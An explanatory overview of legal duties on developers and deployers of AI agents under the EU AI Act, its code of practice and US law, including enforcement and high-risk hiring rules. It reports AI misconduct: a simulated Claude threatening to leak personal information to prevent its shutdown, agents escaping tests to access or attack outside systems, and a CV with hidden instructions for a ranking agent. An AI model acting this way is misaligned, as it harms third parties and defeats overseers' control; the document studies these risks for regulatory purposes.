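# Legal obligations of developers and deployers of autonomous AI agents

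## AI agents, the firms behind them and the kinds of legal duty

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools might be a payment service, a web browser, a company's email account or a program that runs code. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Few laws in Europe or the United States mention agents by name, so the companies that make and use them mostly owe duties under broader laws on powerful AI models, sensitive uses such as hiring, access to computers, and defective products.

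Lawyers now borrow a definition of AI agents from *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD describes agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools when a goal requires them, and adjust as inputs and circumstances change. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide a complex job.

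Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, gives the example of an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds. If the agent wrongly decides that the shop owes a customer $50, it sends the money. A chatbot would only write a reply saying that the shop owes the $50, so an employee could still catch the mistake before any money moved. Baker McKenzie describes the shift from chatbots to agents as a move from content into conduct, because disputes over chatbots have concerned their inputs and outputs, while an agent's actions also fall under the law of contract, negligence and computer access.

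AI agents can make odd mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model, Claude, run a small office vending machine in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and finished the month at a loss. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

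### From the model to the person affected

Several organisations are usually involved in building and using one agent. For an agent that screens job applications, the model developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model. Another company builds the agent by connecting the model to tools and writing its standing instructions, then sells it. The employer that buys the agent and puts it into use is the deployer. A recruiter on the employer's staff who gives the agent its tasks is the user. The applicant is an affected third party, who may never have chosen to deal with an AI system.

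The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, calls the companies that build models and agents "providers". The legal text, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service "under its own name or trademark". A deployer is anyone using an AI system "under its authority", except people using one privately. Both definitions depend on what a company does, so a company that makes an AI system and also uses it is both a provider and a deployer.

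Anthropic, for example, is a model developer, an agent builder and a deployer. It trains Claude, sells a coding agent called Claude Code that runs on Claude, and has its own staff use Claude Code at work, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes.

Roles can also change after a sale. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the amended AI Act, a company takes over as the provider of someone else's system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists or is a safety component of certain regulated products. For example, an employer that adapted a general office assistant to rank job applicants could take on a developer's duties.

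### Four duties

Four duties recur across the laws on both sides of the Atlantic, though their wording and reach differ a good deal.

Transparency duties require a company to disclose something to the public, its customers or the people its software affects. Article 50 of the AI Act, for instance, requires that people know when they are dealing with certain AI systems. The working paper *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies this requirement to agents. Adam Leon Smith, one of its nine authors, summarises the result in a post of the same name, saying that the duty extends beyond the user to everyone the agent's actions reach. On that reading, a stranger who receives an email from an agent should be able to find out that an AI system sent it.

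Safety testing means looking for dangerous abilities and faults, especially before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers of the most capable ones to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits set by its developer or user, and they cannot direct or stop it at the time. Gardhouse and colleagues read the code as requiring tests of how a model behaves inside an agent, with tools and over a long run of actions, as well as how it answers single requests.

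Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link between the AI and the event. US state laws on frontier models (the largest general models) impose a similar duty to report "critical safety incidents". That term has mattered more since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

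Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a person understand, interrupt or reverse what a system does. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Deployers must assign this oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to step in. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, including these, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

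A company's legal duties depend more on what its agent does than on how the agent works. Two agents can share the same model and design but face different requirements. Smith notes that an agent that screens CVs counts as high-risk and is subject to the full set of requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to the transparency rule.

### Before the harm and after it

A company can break any of these duties without hurting anyone. If it skips a required test, an authority can act against it even if the agent has worked perfectly so far. Measures under the AI Act include fines, warnings and withdrawal of the product from the market. Incident reporting belongs with these duties even though it follows an event, because the report goes to an authority and does not compensate anyone.

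In a liability case, someone who has suffered harm sues, and a court decides whether the defendant must pay. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for harm, though they can bring claims under other EU law. A recent California statute, by contrast, applies only in lawsuits. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm had another cause, that they could not have foreseen it, or that others share the blame.

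The two kinds of rule are connected in practice. Smith argues that failing to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement would be strong evidence of a defect under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. A company that neglects this duty may therefore have that failure used against it later in court.

Legal texts also differ in how strongly they bind. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. Some US rules on automated decision systems (software that makes or shapes decisions about people) are regulations of this kind. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself legislation and is directly binding in every member state.

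Guidance is advice from an agency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies, for example, have urged organisations to give AI agents the least access they need, log what they do and keep people overseeing them. Ignoring this advice is not in itself an offence, but Baker McKenzie reads it as a sign of what regulators will come to expect. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but it has more legal effect, because developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

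A presidential executive order directs the federal government and affects companies indirectly. For example, an order of June 2026 told the Department of Justice to prioritise enforcing criminal law against AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully.

A court ruling settles a particular dispute and can influence how later courts read the same law. Few courts have ruled on agents so far, and some of the rulings are provisional. In one early case, a US district court granted a large online marketplace a preliminary injunction against an AI browsing agent, but the order is on hold during the appeal.

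US states can pass their own laws on most subjects, so a company that sells an agent nationwide may owe different duties in different states. A valid federal law can override conflicting state law (preemption), but people disagree about how far Congress should preempt state AI laws.

### Why autonomy strains these duties

The amount of work that agents can do between human checks has grown quickly. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. METR measures length by the hours a human expert would need, so the time horizon reflects how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

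Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

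Some people doubt that such figures are a good guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those seen in practice at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. METR itself cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

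Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI has announced it reached its goal for September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. These accounts can all be true, because completing some long tasks is easier than completing them reliably. The legal difficulty does not depend on the highest estimate, since a task that would take a person an hour can already involve many separate actions that nobody looked at.

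Testing and oversight both depend on someone being able to predict roughly what a system might do, and the deployer of an agent often can't. Agents can handle some tasks well and fail at others. The vending-machine agent could source products and manage stock, but it also gave products away. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude had a broad goal and access to a fictional company's email. When the emails showed that managers planned to shut the system down, Claude threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A deployer would probably not have found this behaviour described in the product manual.

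The usual emergency controls have the same problem. A kill switch that shuts a system down after a particular event only helps if someone specified that event in advance. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has paid a stranger.

The obvious remedy, having a person approve every step, would take away much of what the deployer paid for. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. In Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

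Experienced users still watched the agent to some extent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work from start to stop. Oversight was lower on harder work. Among business customers who connect to Claude directly, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic concludes that legally requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the standard should be whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its best data also come from programming, where a person can run the code to see whether it works, and there is no such quick test for medical or legal tasks.

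Monitoring also comes too late for some actions. Smith argues that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when it is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, and recommends a confirmation step before the agent sends an external email or executes a transaction. This would be much less work than approving every action, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. That estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and saw each one largely in isolation. The share would presumably be far higher for an agent that issues refunds all day.

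The number of companies involved is another difficulty, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". The model developer has the most technical expertise, but it cannot anticipate risks that arise only when another company combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting. The deployer knows the setting but must rely on others to explain the model's limits. Even after release, the developer has only partial information about how its model is used. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same agent run, and it cannot tell whether a financial trade Claude orders is real or part of a test.

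Incident reporting is difficult because someone must trace the harm to the AI before a provider has to report it, and the evidence may be spread across the model, the agent's instructions, an outside tool and the deployer's records. Public information is of little help. Smith cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of agents on the market, which found that fewer than 20% of agent developers disclose a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations. The companies that supply the tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so they fall outside the AI Act's categories. For these suppliers, the Act relies mainly on the contract terms that the provider of a high-risk system can negotiate with them.

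## EU duties on developers of the most capable models

Under Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, the company that trains the model behind an agent has its own duties, regardless of who builds or uses the agent. These articles cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

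A company that only connects someone else's model to tools does not take on these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, a threshold few agent builders would come near.

### The test for systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the products built on a model. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This total includes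 later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The US state laws on frontier models start at ten times the EU threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

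The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters because better training methods may make a smaller model highly capable. The criteria include the number of business users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so a model's usefulness for agents can count towards its designation.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model. They must show it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most important for agents, they must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The builder of a refund agent, for example, depends on the model's developer to learn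 which kinds of instruction the model tends to get wrong. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
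- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent breaks into another company's servers but damages nothing, the break-in does not clearly meet this definition.

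### The code of practice

Article 55 is less than a page long. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for developers of all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter starts by writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and sets out how the company will respond when a model reaches each tier. Before releasing a model, the company tests it for the four risks the code always covers (weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and looks for others. It can continue developing, selling or using the model only if it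 judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining that judgment.

The tests can include benchmarks, simulated tasks and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, including with tools, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

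The code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI systems that autonomously improve other AI systems among the causes of loss of control. The company must consider whether a model can escape oversight and whether it tends to try.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no separate chapter on models that a company uses only internally, but several of its commitments apply to them. Signatories must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, when they run lighter tests at points they set in advance. Their security measures must also address the possibility that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems. But the full assessment and the report are due only when the model goes on the market. A developer that kept its best model for its own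 staff could therefore delay the closest scrutiny, even while the model worked as an agent across the company's internal systems.

The code also puts deadlines on the Act's "without undue delay". Each runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
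| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The entry for cybersecurity breaches may cover the server example above, since a break-in can be serious without destroying anything. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

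By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Developers who refuse to sign the code still have duties under the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way.

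### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office oversees some agents as well as models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore oversee Anthropic's Claude Code, while national authorities would generally supervise an agent that another company built on Claude.

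The Commission has four main powers over model developers:

- **Information requests (Article 91).** It can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts.
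- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response.

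### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler reports that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests, and that the Office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

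By then the Commission had reason to ask about safety, because over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

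Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests that month without naming the companies. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The AI Office also got help from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that can alert it to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically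 harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information from model developers, and such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

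### Whether the Act reaches a test inside the lab

Both incidents happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could still fall under the Act as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

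Two limits on the exemption help the Commission. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it would not cover tests on a model that customers are already using. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, though this limit does not fit an escape well. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to reach other companies' systems.

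Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Act's preamble, in a passage about models that companies use purely internally, also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble guides courts in reading a law but does not create duties by itself. The lawyers' objection therefore looks strongest for a model its developer has never released, and quite weak for one already on sale.

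The companies' duties were already in force when the incidents came to light in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until August.

### Relying on developers' own declarations

Some critics worry more about whether anyone checks what developers tell the AI Office than about the Act's reach. In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Others who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about such things as computing use and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with its full range of powers, from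 evaluations to market removal and fines. Uuk's summary of the letter appears in a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk.

Much of the system does work as the letter's signatories describe. A developer adds up its own computing, sets its own risk tiers, runs most of its own tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is also usually the first to know about an incident. In its autumn requests, for example, the AI Office asked the companies whose models had breached containment how often this had happened. The signatories wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems, while the Commission was still asking whether the EU had been affected.

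The law provides ways to check what a developer reports. The code calls for outside evaluators, although the developer chooses them and can sometimes go without them. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower channel, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. A false answer to an information request can itself lead to a fine. Most importantly, the AI Office can demand access to a model and run its own tests.

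It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to do this regularly. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has since joined as lead scientific adviser and will support its work on model testing. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but most of its members work in academia, according to European Commission information.

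The Commission had defended the Act before the letter appeared, when Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Yet in September the Commission had joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). These positions are compatible if the Commission thinks its own rules are sound but wants similar ones elsewhere. Neither position addresses the complaint about verification, which concerns how the EU applies its existing rules.

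Mätzler, writing from the industry side, says the AI Office was very cooperative before August and now expects developers to have their documentation ready. Written records make a false claim riskier because investigators can compare them with later answers. But developers still write the records, so the AI Office would have a stronger check if it tested a model itself. In early December, the spokesperson said it had not yet done so in either the OpenAI or the Anthropic case.

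## EU duties when an agent is used for high-risk work

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, unlike its duties on model developers, depend on each system's intended purpose, which a customer can change after buying the system.

An employer that starts using an office agent to screen job applicants may take on the duties of a company that builds high-risk AI, even if nobody has altered the software. Suppose the employer bought the agent to schedule meetings, and it reads calendars, proposes times and emails invitations without asking anyone first. Some months later, the employer receives 3,000 applications for a job, and the head of recruitment tells the agent to read them all, rank the applicants, invite the top 20 to interview and reject the rest.

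Most of those duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

The same regulation added the term "agentic AI" to an annex of the Act. The annex lists codes that outside assessors use to state which kinds of system they are qualified to check. The new entry creates no duty for anyone who makes or uses an agent.

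### When the assistant becomes high-risk

Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or serves a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, particularly those that filter applications and evaluate candidates.

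Scheduling ordinary meetings is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Scheduling job interviews is closer to a listed use because it is part of recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat an interview scheduler as exempt because its work is purely logistical. This is one of four exemptions in Article 6(3), and the draft's examples show why none of them covers ranking candidates.

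| Exemption | Task that qualifies | Why ranking applicants does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews, or checking that an applicant is on a professional register | A score or rank is a value judgement |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | No person has assessed the applicants yet |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias | The agent is judging live applications |
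| Preparatory task | Converting applications to another file format | The agent evaluates each applicant, which shapes the decision |

Ranking would still count as high-risk even if it fitted one of these descriptions, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they would do a job.

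Under the European Commission's draft, the employer's system would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved the ranking, because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so providing it cannot exempt the system.

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. If one agent extracts facts from CVs, another scores them and a third sends the invitations, the draft treats their linked actions as a single high-risk system. A scheduling tool keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separate from the tool that ranks candidates.

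A provider that relies on an exemption decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can review that decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an employer that sets the assistant to rank applicants becomes its provider, and the original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system. The employer then has a provider's duties for the ranking tool as well as a deployer's duties for using it.

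Under the amended Article 25, the vendor must normally give the new provider technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and provide enough access to test the system. A vendor that fails to do so can be fined.

But the vendor owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not make the system high-risk. Although this is fair to a vendor whose customer ignored the warning, it leaves the employer responsible for testing an agent that it did not build and may not be able to inspect. Most employers would realistically have to stop using the agent for hiring or buy a tool made for recruitment.

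All of this assumes the assistant was not high-risk when the employer bought it. If it was, the vendor is the provider and the employer is only a deployer. Which of them has the heavier duties therefore depends on the purpose the vendor gave the assistant.

### Whether an open-ended agent has an intended purpose

The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that this purpose determines whether a stand-alone system falls under Annex III. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation are evidence of the intended purpose.

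The definition works well for a diary tool but fits badly with an agent that can browse the web, use email and run code, because the vendor is selling it to do whatever the user asks. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing its agent's purpose narrowly, or whether authorities may consider how customers actually use it.

The Commission's draft treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the vendor presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples encourage them.

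Two vendors could thus sell the same assistant and have different legal duties. A vendor that advertises help with "any office task" would already be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never mentions recruitment and most customers only schedule meetings. The other vendor states in all its materials that the assistant is for scheduling and that customers must not use it to assess people. If a customer then used it to rank applicants, that customer would become the provider of the high-risk system.

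Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, calls the draft's approach a "very significant expansion" that could bring the vendors and users of chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper presenting a safety test for agents, discusses an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. It concludes that the agent's vendor bears the provider's duties, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose.

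That conclusion holds for the first vendor but is too strong for the second. The draft's point about human involvement concerns people who supervise a system's output. Article 25 separately covers a customer that gives a system a new purpose, and makes that customer the provider.

Another objection to the draft is based on the Act's text, which distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under the draft, a foreseeable use can become an intended one if the vendor says nothing about it. The Commission's reading is still more sensible for products sold as able to do anything, because otherwise a vendor could escape the rules by keeping its documents vague.

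If a general-purpose agent were high-risk, its vendor would struggle to meet the testing requirement in Article 9 of the EU AI Act. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against measures that they have set in advance and that suit its intended purpose. A vendor can test whether a recruitment tool gives equally qualified men and women similar scores, but it cannot write an equivalent test for every task in the Act's eight high-risk areas. Most vendors will probably exclude high-risk uses instead, which moves the duties to customers who know less about the agent.

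Smith, summarising *AI Agents Under EU Law*, advises vendors of general-purpose agents to restrict high-risk uses by both contract and technical means, or to design for the riskiest misuse they can foresee. An assistant that refuses to score CVs would protect job applicants better than a contract clause they never see. The draft calls for clear and consistent limits in the vendor's materials but does not expressly require a technical block.

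The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### What the provider must do

A provider has the same duties whether it is the vendor or the employer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text.

The provider's first duty is to manage risk under Article 9. Throughout the system's life, it must repeatedly identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants might mark down those with career gaps, which would disadvantage many mothers. An applicant might also hide text in a CV that tells the agent to rank that CV first.

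The provider must finish testing the system before it goes on the market or into use. The provider must also examine its data for bias. Checking whether a ranking disadvantages disabled applicants may require knowing who is disabled, and EU law normally restricts the use of such information. The amended Act allows providers to use it to detect and correct bias if other data would not work, but they must limit access to it and delete it afterwards.

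The system must also log events automatically, so that people can trace what it did and spot new risks. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An investigator would need to see which files an agent opened, which tools it called and what it had stored from earlier tasks, as well as its final scores.

These records matter because an agent's behaviour can change after testing. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is an unplanned change that can require a new assessment. According to Smith, choosing among tools that the provider has already tested and documented is not a substantial modification, but continued training after release may be one if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest case is unexpected drift, such as an agent finding new ways to combine its tools or avoid oversight.

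*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such drift. No court has considered that view, but the reasoning is sound, because a provider cannot show that its test results still apply to the agent if it does not know how the agent has changed.

Article 14 requires the provider to build in human oversight or to specify oversight measures that the deployer can put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

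The provider then writes the technical documentation and instructions for use, sets up a quality management system, declares that the AI system complies, and registers it. For recruitment tools, the provider assesses compliance itself, without an outside body. Smaller companies can use simplified documentation. This would help a small employer that has become a provider by accident, but the employer would still have to do the tests.

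After release, Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement
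- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The report normally goes to the national authority where the incident happened. If the same company made both the agent and its underlying model, it generally goes to the AI Office, which passes it on. The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause, which could include rewriting the agent's instructions.

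For the ranking agent, the most likely serious incident is a breach of discrimination law, which must be reported within 15 days. It may be hard to tell when that period starts, because one rejected applicant over 50 is little evidence of discrimination, and a pattern may appear only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A company that never makes this comparison might never become "aware" of a breach, which is a weakness in a rule based on awareness. However, the provider's separate duty to monitor its system after release should make such ignorance harder to defend.

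### What the employer must do as deployer

An employer that uses a high-risk system has its own duties under Article 26, even if the vendor remains the provider. It must follow the instructions for use and support the people it assigns to oversight. Those people need both training and authority, so a junior recruiter who cannot delay the invitations would not qualify.

This is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems. The European Parliament and Council softened that rule in 2026, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

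The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the system at work, it must inform workers' representatives and the workers affected. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authority. To suspend the agent, the employer would have to withdraw its access to email and applicant records and cancel its queued tasks. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the authority.

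Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital that used an agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have to do one, but a private furniture maker that ranked its applicants with the same agent would not, even though they face much the same risks.

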